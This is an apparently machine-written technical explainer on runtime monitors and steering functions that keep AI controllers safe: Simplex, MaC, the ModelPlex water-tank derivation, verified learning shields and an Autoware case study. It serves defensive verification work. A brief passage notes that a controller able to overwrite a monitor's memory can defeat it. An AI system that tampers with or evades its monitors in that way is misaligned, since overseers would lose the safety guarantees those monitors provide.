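# Provably correct runtime monitors and verified steering functions for AI systems

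## What runtime monitors and steering functions do

A runtime monitor checks a controller's actions while the system runs. When a check fails, the monitor calls a steering function, a simpler routine that brings the system back to safety or keeps it there. Engineers use this pair when they want the performance of a controller they cannot fully verify, often a neural network, and also want a proof that the whole system stays safe. This practice is called runtime assurance.

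An F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016 shows the parts of an override system at work. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet went into a dive, falling from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, three times radioed the order to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), then less than two years in service on the F-16, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this flight.

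Engineers call the system under control the plant. Here it is the aircraft, but it can also be a software environment. The pilot was the component that nobody could verify. A learned component that proposes actions in the pilot's place is called an advanced or primary controller in this literature, or more plainly an AI controller. The monitor in Auto GCAS compares a predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain, adds a buffer, and triggers when the two meet. The steering function is one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. Other names for a steering function are fallback, backup, recovery, baseline or safety controller. "Steering" here means overriding a system's behaviour from outside, not editing a language model's internal activations, which researchers also call steering.

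Runtime monitors and steering functions are attractive because the proof leaves out the AI controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it after updating the controller. They add that engineers should still have some confidence in the primary controller before relying on these safeguards.

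### Simplex and MaC

The best-known layout of this kind, the Simplex architecture, came out of the difficulty of upgrading industrial control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a better process. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to change that code had stopped the line. The usual protection, having several computers vote on each output, did not help. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the new version, and if they upgrade a majority, a bug in the new version wins the vote.

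Their solution was to let the old and new controllers produce different outputs, as long as both satisfied the same requirements. Two such controllers are "analytically redundant", much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. The old, trusted controller can then stand by while the new one runs and the software monitors the plant for signs of trouble. Sha and colleagues divided plant states into operational states, mishaps, and hazardous states between the two. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the architecture to a vapour-deposition process used in semiconductor manufacturing.

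The layout has barely changed since. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a baseline controller, an advanced controller that may contain deep neural networks, and switching logic that gives the baseline control whenever the plant is about to leave the region from which the baseline can still keep it safe. An ASTM standard covers such designs for unmanned aircraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same arrangement as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

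A separate line of work started from ordinary software. The Monitoring and Checking framework (MaC), from the University of Pennsylvania, inserts probes into a program, turns their raw data into events, and checks the events against requirements written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. *Steering of Real-Time Systems Based on Monitoring and Checking* (Sokolsky, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) added a way to act on the result. It defined steering as changing a system's behaviour from outside in response to a deviation from requirements, and split the job into detecting a problem, diagnosing it and invoking a corrective action.

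*Monitoring, Checking, and Steering of Real-Time Systems* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2002) uses an elevator as its example. If the car stops misaligned with the floor, the checker raises an alarm, and a steering action locks the door before the program's door-opening routine can run.

MaC offered a weaker guarantee than Simplex. It was designed for programs that were already mostly correct, and its steering component was meant to restore normal operation after a period of incorrect behaviour. That is enough for two processes that have lost synchronisation over a bad network link, but an aircraft close to the ground could crash before normal operation is restored.

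Kim and colleagues combined the two lines of work in MaCS, the version of MaC with steering, and tested it on an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a motorised cart that must keep moving to hold the pole upright. The monitor tracked the pole's angle, the cart's position and the motor voltage, and its steering action installed the Simplex safety controller. When the researchers loaded a faulty controller that worked well at first and then sent the motor a constant, randomly chosen value, the pole stayed up in every run.

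The control loop ran every 20 milliseconds, but the round trip from measurement through check to switch took 320 milliseconds on average, so about 16 bad commands reached the motor first. Most of the delay came from a data buffer, and in preliminary tests without it, the reaction took less than one control cycle. A proposed alternative, synchronous steering, pauses the program until the checker has confirmed each value. This keeps every bad command from reaching the motor, provided the controlled system can tolerate the pause. The pendulum runs are good evidence, but only about one pendulum and one kind of fault. A broader guarantee would require the designer to specify which states the system may enter and how long a mistake can last.

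### The basic safety theorem

Two sets of states and one length of time are enough. The safe set S contains the states in which the safety requirement holds at that moment: the car has not hit the wall. The recoverable set R contains states from which the steering function can keep the plant in S from then on. The control period ε is the longest time that may pass between two checks by the monitor. Suppose that:

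1. R lies inside S.
2. From any state in R, the steering function keeps the plant in R throughout the next period ε.
3. The monitor allows an action only if every state the plant could reach under that action within ε lies in R. Otherwise the steering function runs until the next check.

Then a plant that starts in R stays in S for as long as the checks continue.

The proof is by induction on the checks. At the first check, the plant is in R by assumption. Suppose the plant is in R at some check. If the monitor allows the proposed action, the plant stays in R through the next check, because that is the condition for allowing it. If the monitor refuses, the steering function runs and keeps the plant in R through the next check. The same argument then applies from that check onward, so the plant always stays in R. Since R lies inside S, the plant never leaves S.

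R is therefore an invariant of the monitored system, a condition that stays true once true. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI controller works. The controller may be badly trained or even hostile, as long as its proposals reach the plant only through the monitor.

The condition on actions applies to every state the plant passes through between two checks, because the plant could leave S and return before the second check. It also applies to every state the model allows, so a designer who is unsure about wind or friction can include that uncertainty in the model, though this makes R smaller.

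A monitor that checks S alone reacts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car driving at a wall at 100 miles per hour. Two feet from the wall, the car still satisfies the constraint because it has not crashed, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

In their model, the car can accelerate or brake by at most 1 unit. Let d be the distance to the wall and v the speed towards it. Full braking stops the car in a distance of v²/2, so while the car is approaching the wall, R is the set where v² ≤ 2d. Full braking keeps 2d − v² constant until the car stops, so the steering function keeps the car in R.

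Now suppose the control period is half a time unit and the car is at d = 2.1 with v = 2. This state is in S and just inside R, since stopping takes a distance of 2. The AI controller proposes full acceleration, and the monitor allows it because it checks only whether the car has hit anything. Half a time unit later, d = 0.975 and v = 2.5. The car still has not hit anything, so the check passes again, but stopping now takes a distance of 3.125. Even if the car brakes fully from here, it hits the wall at a speed of about 2.07.

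A correct monitor looks one period ahead. Before it allows full acceleration for a time ε, it must confirm that the car will still be in R afterwards, and a line of algebra turns that into

d ≥ v²/2 + 2vε + ε².

At v = 2 and ε = 0.5 the car needs 4.25 units of room, more than double its stopping distance. The extra terms are needed because the monitor checks only at intervals, and they grow with ε. The pendulum's 320 milliseconds would have made them larger, because ε has to cover the whole worst-case delay before a switch takes effect, however often the sensor reports.

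### How much freedom is left

A monitor is sound if everything it allows satisfies the specification. Soundness is easy to achieve, since a monitor that refuses everything is sound. A monitor with an empty R is also sound, because the empty set trivially meets the theorem's conditions on R, but then the plant can never start. Permissiveness, which is how much safe behaviour the monitor leaves to the AI controller, is harder to achieve.

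In the car example, a monitor can be more permissive without being less safe if it checks the proposed action instead of always assuming the worst one. Coasting for half a unit at v = 2 needs only 3 units of room, so at d = 3.5 such a monitor refuses full acceleration but allows coasting. A monitor that always assumes the worst action would refuse both. For an approaching car, the set v² ≤ 2d is also the largest possible R, because a crash is inevitable from any state outside it. The largest R is rarely this easy to find for real plants. Maderbacher and colleagues note that verification tools overestimate where the plant might go and that these errors accumulate, which shrinks the R that a designer can prove and triggers needless switches. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) reports that computing the most permissive safe monitor is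 undecidable in general for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete jumps.

People turn off monitors that interfere too much. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find the right moment to intervene, a 1995 study had pilots fly at the ground and start a recovery when they became too afraid to continue. Based on the results, the designers decided that a recovery that begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance.

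### Which properties a monitor can enforce

The theorem covers only safety properties, which are requirements of the form "nothing bad ever happens". This restriction has a theoretical basis.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines what a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation. It describes such monitors as security automata. One example, which forbids sending messages after reading a file, needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The automaton has no transition for a send in the "file read" state, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send a message.

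Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes a single run, so the policy must judge each run on its own. This excludes a ban on information flow, which depends on what the program would have done in other runs. The monitor also has no access to future steps, so it must stop a run that has broken the rule even if a later step would have put things right. Any rejection must happen after finitely many steps.

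A monitor can never establish a violation of a requirement such as "something good eventually happens." Such requirements are liveness properties, which by definition any finite run can still go on to satisfy. In Schneider's commercial example, an automaton can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything other than deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can simply stop.

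Halting a program is also a poor remedy for physical processes, which continue after it stops. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property, but a halting monitor cannot enforce it because stopping the program does not stop the clock. The monitor could enforce the rule if the rule counted execution steps instead of seconds. Basin et al. (2012) later rebuilt the theory around the difference between actions a mechanism can prevent and actions it can only observe. Shutting down a diving aircraft's controller does not stop the dive, which a halting monitor can only observe. The monitor therefore needs a steering function to call.

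*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the monitor's powers with edit automata, which can suppress a program's action or insert one on its behalf. A monitor can then hold back a doubtful sequence of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, and release the whole sequence once it becomes legal. Databases treat unfinished transactions in much the same way.

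With this technique, edit automata can enforce every safety property that a monitor can compute and that permits doing nothing. They can also enforce some liveness properties, such as the rule that any program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor withholds every action until the audit arrives. If it never arrives, the output is an empty run, which the rule must allow. The monitor therefore ensures that no other action takes effect without an audit, but not that an audit eventually happens.

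Apart from one corner case, the properties that edit automata can enforce in this way are all renewal properties. Ligatti and colleagues call a property a renewal property if an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid, and they show how to build an edit automaton for any reasonable one. In the corner case, the monitor can work out the only valid way for a run to continue and insert those actions itself. Some familiar requirements are not renewal properties, such as "every resource that a program opens, it eventually closes" when there are two or more resources. A program can keep overlapping them forever, closing each one eventually but never reaching a moment when all are closed.

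The technique also requires actions that can be delayed. A monitor cannot hold back an email until it has seen how the program handles the reply. Delaying motor commands is a bigger problem, because the plant keeps moving while the monitor holds them. In physical systems, monitors are mainly limited to replacing one command with another. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* describes such monitors for controllers that an attacker may have corrupted. The monitors suppress or correct wrong actions, and issue the right ones when the controller fails to.

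Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property, which a monitor can check. A monitor can never detect a violation of "the car eventually reaches the exit", because the car might still get there later. If the requirement is "the car reaches the exit within 60 seconds", the monitor can detect a violation when the time runs out. Maderbacher and colleagues handle such requirements by adding a clock to the model. The states in S and R then include the time remaining as well as the position and speed, and the steering function must be able to meet the deadline from every state in R.

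Könighofer and colleagues also criticise the older enforcement work because most of it changes a system's behaviour only when the next step would break the rule. With a learning agent in a physical environment, this may be too late, for the same reason it was too late for the car. They instead treat the environment as an opponent in a game and find the states from which the agent can always avoid losing. This set of states serves as R, and monitors built this way are called shields.

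### Four meanings of "provably correct"

A developer who calls a monitored system provably correct may have proved any of four claims, and proving one does little to establish the others. The example of the car and the wall shows how the claims differ.

The narrowest claim is that the monitor matches its specification. The specification is the inequality d ≥ v²/2 + 2vε + ε², and the proof shows that the monitor permits full acceleration only when the inequality holds. Synthesis constructs a monitor automatically from a specification and guarantees that the monitor meets it. If someone typed 2vε as vε in the specification, the monitor will still match it but enforce the wrong inequality.

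Another claim is that the specification implies safety. For the car, this took some algebra and the theorem. The claim also requires the formal statement to mean what people wanted, which cannot be proved. Schneider warns that a rule against sending after reading protects a file only if the formal term "send" covers every way a program can send a message, including obscure ones.

The designer must also prove that the steering function works, which here means that full braking keeps the car in R from every state in R. Designers often skip this proof because it has to hold for unlimited time, and the available tools can't always establish that. Maderbacher and colleagues observe that the original Simplex papers, and many recent ones, assume a verified baseline controller and correct switching logic. But the induction uses the steering function in every period in which the monitor refuses an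 action, so the theorem is unproven unless the steering function is proved to work or the system checks each recovery path afresh before relying on it.

The last claim is that the running code matches the model, and here the car itself must match it too. The model has exact arithmetic, brakes that deliver 1 unit of deceleration on any road, and a check at least every half unit of time. In a real car, rounding, ice and a busy processor can break these assumptions. Sokolsky and colleagues built MaC because formal verification typically examines a specification and not its implementation. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real system deviates significantly from it.

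A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to apply to the real system, including the compiler, the processor, the sensors and the assumptions about the brakes. It also includes the monitor's isolation, since a program that can overwrite the monitor's memory can defeat it. Auto GCAS has hardware and software integrity tests for this reason. Without them, if the inertial navigation system failed, the manoeuvre that saved the student over Arizona could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

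## A water tank: deriving the monitor from a safety proof

The monitor for the car and the wall depends on an inequality that someone has to derive by hand, and any algebra mistake would carry over into the monitor. ModelPlex automates the derivation. Given a model of the system and a proof that the model is safe, it produces a monitor and a proof that the monitor is correct. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), which expands a 2014 conference paper, describes the method in full and uses a water tank as its running example.

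A controller sets the flow f into the tank, in litres per second, with negative values for draining. The water level x has to stay between 0 and a maximum m. The controller reads the level at least once every ε seconds, so whatever flow it picks may continue for that long. The largest inflow that cannot overfill the tank in that time is (m − x)/ε, and the outlet drains at most 1 litre per second. A safe controller therefore keeps to

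−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

The inlet pipe is also limited to 1 litre per second. The final model omits this limit, and the proof doesn't depend on it.

### The model and its safety theorem

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for systems that mix program steps with continuous motion. Its programs, known as hybrid programs, can contain differential equations next to ordinary assignments. One round of the tank begins with the controller's choice:

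f := ∗; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)

The step f := ∗ gives f any value at all, and the test after the question mark throws out every run in which the condition fails. Between them, they let the controller pick any flow within the limits. The plant follows:

t := 0; {x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

A stopwatch t starts at zero. The level then changes at rate f and the stopwatch at rate 1, for any length of time, as long as the level is not negative and the stopwatch has not passed ε. α denotes the whole round, and α∗ denotes that round repeated any number of times.

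The model covers every controller that respects the limits, whether it is three lines of code or a neural network, so the proof does not need to describe the AI controller.

Two operators turn programs into statements. [α]φ means that φ holds after all runs of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run. The safety theorem for the tank is

(0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0) → [α∗](0 ≤ x ≤ m).

If the level starts between 0 and m, it remains in that range through any number of rounds, whichever permitted flows the controller chooses. The proof is by induction on the rounds, with the invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ m. If a round starts at level x, the level after t seconds is x + f·t. Since f is at most (m − x)/ε and t is at most ε, this level never exceeds m. The lower bound holds because the model rules out negative water levels.

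The induction has no time limit, which is an advantage over the main alternative, computing the system's reachable states. Mitsch points out in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that tools for doing this accumulate overestimates, and that in practice their guarantees last for seconds at most. Guarantees that short are of little use for a flight of several hours.

A theorem about all runs can also be true only because there are no runs. If no flow could pass the test, dL would discard every run and the theorem would still hold. The tank model avoids this problem because f = 0 passes the test at every level from 0 to m.

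### Why the obvious checks fail

The theorem is about the model, and the real tank may differ from it. A valve can stick, a pipe can leak, and the AI controller can ignore the limit. A monitor therefore has to compare the real tank with the model while the tank runs.

Mitsch and Platzer reject two easy candidates for the monitor. One checks the safety condition, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, but this detects a problem too late, as it did for the car.

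Checking the invariant at runtime is also too late, because once the system has left the invariant, the proof no longer guarantees that the steering function works. For the car, the invariant v² ≤ 2d is stricter than "has not crashed", so this check at least fails earlier. For the tank, the invariant and the safety condition are the same formula, so it gives no earlier warning. A more basic problem is that the invariant stays true while the system behaves like the model, but it can also be true when the system doesn't. A level of 9.4 litres in a 10-litre tank satisfies the invariant whether the valves work or not.

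So the monitor has to check steps as well as states. It checks whether the model allows a change from the previous reading to the current one.

### From a question about runs to a formula

Write x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ for the values after a step, and x for the level before it. The step fits the model exactly when

⟨α∗⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

is true, that is, when some run of the model starts from the old values and ends at the new ones. Mitsch and Platzer prove this equivalence for any hybrid program. The formula is already a perfect monitor, except that evaluating it means searching through loops, arbitrary choices and differential equations, which no controller has time for.

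Their solution is to try to prove the formula in advance. The proof can't be completed, because the formula's truth depends on readings that nobody has taken yet. But the prover can reduce the formula to plain arithmetic about the readings, and that arithmetic is the monitor. For the tank, the attempt goes as follows.

1. Unroll the loop once. If a single round explains the step, then "any number of rounds" explains it too, so α can replace α∗. This makes the monitor slightly stricter, because it now rejects a step that would take two rounds.
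2. Turn the program into logic. The arbitrary choice f := ∗ becomes "there is an f", and the test becomes a condition on it: ∃f (−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ ⟨plant⟩(…)).
3. Solve the differential equation. Under a constant flow, the level after time T is x + f·T. The plant can produce the step if there is a duration T with x⁺ = x + f·T, f⁺ = f and t⁺ = T, and if at every moment up to T the level was not negative and the stopwatch had not passed ε.
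4. Eliminate the quantifiers. The equations from the previous step force f to be f⁺ and T to be t⁺, so "there is" disappears. "At every moment" disappears as well. The level moves in a straight line, and if it is not negative at the start or the end, it is not negative in between.

This leaves

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε.

Each step replaces a formula with one that is equivalent to it or implies it, so any pair of readings that passes the final check also satisfies the original formula. This proves that the monitor is sound.

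An engineer could have written this formula by reading the model, but Mitsch and Platzer show that it is easy to make mistakes this way. One mistake is to require t⁺ = 0 because the model contains t := 0, even though the stopwatch keeps running after that reset. Another is to check x ≥ 0 at only one end of the step.

Quantifier elimination can be extremely slow, with a worst-case running time doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but it runs only at design time. At runtime, the monitor just plugs numbers into the resulting formula, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. Because computers round those numbers, Mitsch and Platzer evaluate the formula with interval arithmetic, which represents each real value by a pair of floating-point bounds. Rounding can then make the monitor reject a safe action, but not accept an unsafe one.

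### Controller, model and prediction monitors

ModelPlex derives three monitors this way. They run at different times and catch different faults. For example, a tank might have m = 10, ε = 1 and a current level of 9.4.

The controller monitor checks a proposed command before it reaches the valves. A differential equation in dL may run for zero time, so the derivation can leave out the plant's dynamics, and the tank's monitor only has to check the limits on f⁺ and the condition x ≥ 0. At a level of 9.4, the upper limit on f⁺ is (10 − 9.4)/1 = 0.6. If the AI controller proposes 0.9, the level could reach 10.3 before the next decision, so the monitor rejects the command and the steering function's command goes to the valves instead. If that command is a full drain of −1, the level a second later is 8.4.

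The theorem for this monitor assumes that the invariant holds in the starting state. If the check passes, then the verified controller could have made the same choice, the invariant still holds after that choice, and the plant model can continue from the resulting state. The safety theorem then covers the next ε seconds, provided that the water behaves as modelled.

The model monitor tests that proviso by evaluating the whole formula at the start of each control cycle, using the previous and current readings. Suppose the AI controller proposes 0.5, which is allowed. A second later the level should be 9.9, but the sensor reads 9.95. The readings violate the equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, so the steering function takes over, although nothing has spilled yet. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a state that the safety theorem covers, and every consecutive pair of readings passes the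 model monitor, then the latest state is safe.

This monitor can still detect a deviation too late. If the controller had proposed 0.6, which is also allowed, the same unexplained 0.05 would have brought the level to 10.05, and the monitor would have detected the deviation just after the tank overflowed.

The prediction monitor guards against this by allowing a command only if the invariant would hold throughout the next period under every deviation up to some bound δ. For the tank with δ = 0.05, the limit on inflow drops from 0.6 to 0.55. A command of 0.6 now fails, while 0.5 passes because even the worst case ends at 9.95. This gives a stronger theorem. If the invariant holds now and the check passes, the invariant holds in every state that the disturbed plant can reach within ε, including between readings.

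That theorem assumes bounded disturbance, meaning that the real rate of change stays between f − δ and f + δ for a modelled rate f and a known δ, and that the monitor runs at least once every ε. Unless the plant's rate of change is limited, no finite set of readings can show what happened between them. If the real system can deviate from the model without limit, no controller can keep it safe. The bound comes from measurements or engineering judgement, not from the proof. Without a bound, ModelPlex still produces correct tests for deviations at the moments when the sensors report, but the steering function can only try to keep the system safe, without a guarantee.

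The steering function also has to be stronger than the disturbance. In the ideal model, stopping the flow is always safe. But if the tank is full and has an unexplained inflow of 0.05, it will overflow even after the steering function stops the flow, so the steering function must drain it instead.

Real sensor readings would almost never satisfy x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ exactly, so a monitor that required exact equality would call the steering function almost constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include the expected errors in the model. In one version, the measured level xₛ is off by up to u, the valves deliver up to d times the commanded flow, and the controller's clock runs slow by up to c. The upper limit on the commanded flow becomes (m − xₛ − u)(1 − c)/(dε). With a sensor error of 0.1, valves that overshoot by 5% and a clock that is 2% slow, the limit at a measured level of 9.4 falls from 0.6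 to about 0.47. This always narrows the range of flows the AI controller can choose, but the monitor no longer reacts to errors within the expected bounds.

Mitsch and Platzer also prove that an algorithm can always construct all three monitors, and can decide whether a given monitor is correct, if the model meets three conditions. The model must consist of a controller followed by a plant, with no further loops inside either. Its differential equations must have solutions that ordinary arithmetic can express, and the disturbance must be a constant amount added to the rate. Controller monitors can be constructed for more models, because their derivation doesn't use the differential equations.

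### Five case studies

These results come from KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. Its correctness depends on a small core that applies the axioms. Search procedures called tactics select which axiom the core applies next, so a badly written tactic may fail to find a proof but cannot create a false one. Monitor synthesis is itself a tactic, so it also produces a proof.

Mitsch and Platzer tried it on the tank and on four models from earlier verification projects: adaptive cruise control, a speed-limit system for cars, a ground robot that avoids obstacles, and the European Train Control System (ETCS). The sizes below are the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in each controller monitor.

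| Model | Steps in the safety proof | Size of controller monitor | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 38 | 12 | 0.3 s |
| Cruise control | 969 | 78 | 3.3 s |
| Speed limit | 410 | 163 | 2.1 s |
| Ground robot | 3,350 | 108 | 23.4 s |
| ETCS | 193 | 153 (older tool) | none given |

All of these monitors are small enough to evaluate in every control cycle. A hard safety proof doesn't imply a large monitor. The proof for the robot is about seventeen times as long as the one for the train, but the robot's monitor is smaller.

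An earlier prototype, built on the previous version of the prover, split the derivation into many branches that repeated almost the same conditions, and its model monitor for the speed-limit system grew to 19,850 operators. It also simplified its monitors with unverified outside software, so the prover had to check the result again. For cruise control and the robot, this took more than 1,000 seconds. KeYmaera X works on the formula in place and needs no such check.

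The automation was uneven, though. KeYmaera X could not yet handle differential inequalities, so the only model monitor it produced was the tank's, with 58 operators. The study's only prediction monitor, also for the tank, had the strongest theorem but the least tool support. It came from the older prototype, and a person had to carry out 31 of its 135 proof steps.

Mitsch and Platzer also simulated the tank, with a decision every two seconds and a controller deliberately set to fill too fast. Four seconds in, the controller monitor rejected a command and the fail-safe action drained the tank. From second 12 to second 14, they added a small inflow that the model did not include. The controller monitor could not detect the inflow because the command was within the limits. The model monitor flagged it at second 14, and draining kept the tank from overflowing. They note that this worked because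 the disturbance was small.

### Verified monitors around a learner

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, and in a physical system some errors can cause crashes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) used ModelPlex monitors to restrict which actions the learner may try, a method they call justified speculative control.

The learner still influences the choice of action when its first proposal is unsafe. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), the software tests the possible actions against the ModelPlex condition and takes the permitted action to which the learner assigns the highest probability. Suppose the learner at the tank ranks a flow of 0.9 first, then 0.5, then −1. At a level of 9.4, the software rejects 0.9 and sets the flow to 0.5. This is a much gentler correction than a full drain,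 and the learner can keep exploring among the safe flows.

The restriction ensures safety only if the model is accurate, so Fulton and Platzer also run a model monitor. While the readings fit the model, the learner must stay within the verified choices. When they stop fitting, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn its way back to a part of the state space that the model covers. Fulton and Platzer proved that the safety guarantee carries over to the learning agent. In a simple model of adaptive cruise control, the agent kept the performance benefits of learning.

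Outside the model, the agent has nothing verified to rely on, and whether it gets back depends on what it learns. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tries to narrow this gap by starting from several candidate models and changing the differential equations, the control program and the safety proof together so that they continue to match. The 2018 method also assumes that the state is given as a list of known quantities, such as positions and speeds. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) sets out to apply such filters to learners that aren't given these quantities.

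Mitsch also describes using the distance to the monitor's limit as part of the reward during training. At a level of 9.4, a proposed flow of 0.5 is 0.1 inside the limit and a flow of 0.9 is 0.3 outside it. The learner gets this feedback immediately, without having to overflow the tank. The purpose is to produce a controller that rarely triggers the monitor.

The same formula can make the runtime check on the controller unnecessary. VerSAILLE, which *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* also covers, searches in advance for a state inside the invariant where the network's action would violate the controller monitor. If there is no such state, the network can run without that monitor. If there is one, Mitsch suggests retraining the network or shielding it in the regions where it fails. Either way, the result assumes that the plant behaves like the model, and only a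 runtime check can test that.

### Synthesising the limits themselves

ModelPlex starts from a model that already contains the limit (m − x)/ε, so someone has to find that limit first. This takes a minute for a tank, but it is usually harder. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) observe in *CESAR* that engineers are good at describing the physics and listing the possible actions, but that the exact conditions for safety are much harder to find, and most first designs are wrong.

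A control envelope is a model, like the tank's, that permits a whole family of controllers and is safe in every run. CESAR takes an envelope whose conditions are left blank and fills them in. One of its examples is a train at position p with speed v, which must not pass a point e. The train can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and its controller chooses between them at least once every T seconds. CESAR has to find the states from which the train can stay safe at all and the states in which it may accelerate.

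CESAR treats this as a game. One player chooses the train's actions, and the opponent decides how long each action lasts, up to T. The states from which the first player can always win form the largest recoverable set. Differential game logic, which extends dL with two players, can express this set exactly, but using that expression directly would require solving a game at runtime.

So CESAR makes the game harder for the train, by allowing it only to brake. If the train can win under the harder rules, it can win under the real ones. The resulting set is therefore safe, though it may be smaller than necessary. Braking again and again is the same as braking once for a long time, so the loop disappears and the equation for a braking train gives e − p > v²/2B. The train may accelerate if it will still satisfy that condition when the period ends, which works out as

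e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

With A = B = 1, the right-hand side is v²/2 + 2vT + T², the same expression as for the car and the wall, but here a program derived it.

Committing to one action forever is sometimes too restrictive. Kabra and colleagues describe a robot in an L-shaped corridor that can move only left or down, at a constant speed. No single action keeps it safe in the horizontal part, because it has to go left to the corner and then turn down. CESAR therefore also allows fallbacks that switch actions a limited number of times. For the corridor, it derived that the horizontal part is safe only if the robot travels less than the corridor's width between two decisions. A designer could easily miss this condition, which is needed because a faster robot could pass the turning before its next decision.

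Besides safety, CESAR must ensure that at least one action is available in every state of the recoverable set. This rules out a test for the tank that no flow could pass, which would have made the safety theorem trivially true.

CESAR took 14 to 49 seconds on each of eight benchmarks, and KeYmaera X then proved each result correct in 8 to 44 seconds. Six of the eight envelopes are optimal, meaning they allow everything a safe envelope can allow, although the researchers checked optimality by hand. The other two, for a parachute jump and a robot called Curvebot, involve differential equations without a usable solution, so CESAR relies on approximations. The amount of computation needed for quantifier elimination still limits how complex a problem CESAR can handle.

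Two papers address other manual steps. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) connects numerical tools to the prover. Such tools use simple geometric shapes called zonotopes to enclose the states a system can reach, and the paper's pipeline goes from zonotopes to control envelopes with proofs in dL. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on justified speculative control and points out that ModelPlex requires the user to supply an explicit fallback policy for each case. ModelPlex proves that the monitor matches the model, but it does not generate the steering function.

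### A self-driving stack

These examples are all small models that researchers wrote for the purpose. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, tried the approach on the controller in Autoware, an open-source self-driving system used on real roads. The controller receives a planned path as a series of waypoints and computes the wheel angle and acceleration needed to follow it.

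The real controller was too complicated for KeYmaera X, in part because its equations contain sines and cosines. Ishii replaced it with a simpler model that describes the next waypoint relative to the vehicle and permits any curvature and acceleration within certain limits. For this model, Ishii proved that the vehicle stays within a set distance of an arc to the waypoint, that it has the right speed if it reaches the waypoint, and that some sequence of commands gets it there. Ishii had to write the proof from scratch because an earlier proof of a similar model used tactics that KeYmaera X no longer offers.

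The monitor checks whether Autoware's actual behaviour stays within the model's limits. Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in two different simulators, and cut the recordings into short stretches, each leading up to one waypoint. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, 83.9% of the stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one satisfied every condition and reached the waypoint. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the figures fell to 63.9% and 43.7%.

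No stretch that satisfied all the conditions missed its waypoint at any tolerance Ishii tested. This is good experimental evidence that the conditions are the right ones, but the theorem proves only that some sequence of commands reaches the waypoint, and Autoware might have issued a different one.

The remaining stretches matter more for runtime assurance. At the first pair of tolerances, about 16% of them in one simulator and 23% in the other either started outside the model's conditions or later broke them, so the proof did not apply. Most of these vehicles were probably in no danger, since the conditions concern accuracy, not collisions. But a monitor that called a steering function each time would constantly interrupt the drive. Ishii wrote the monitor by hand, as a script that reads the recordings afterwards, and left live enforcement to future work.

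## A ground robot: carrying the proof down to machine code

ModelPlex produces a formula, which has to become a program before a robot can run it. If someone writes that program by hand, as with Ishii's script, no proof connects it to the model. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a short summary of research on this gap, points out that it isn't obvious how to execute a ModelPlex monitor, because the monitor calculates with real numbers, which processors don't use.

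There are other gaps. A dL model may allow the controller any value within limits, but a program has to pick one. Sensors and motors appear in the model as plain assignments, but on a robot they depend on driver software. Then a compiler translates the program into machine code, and compilers have bugs.

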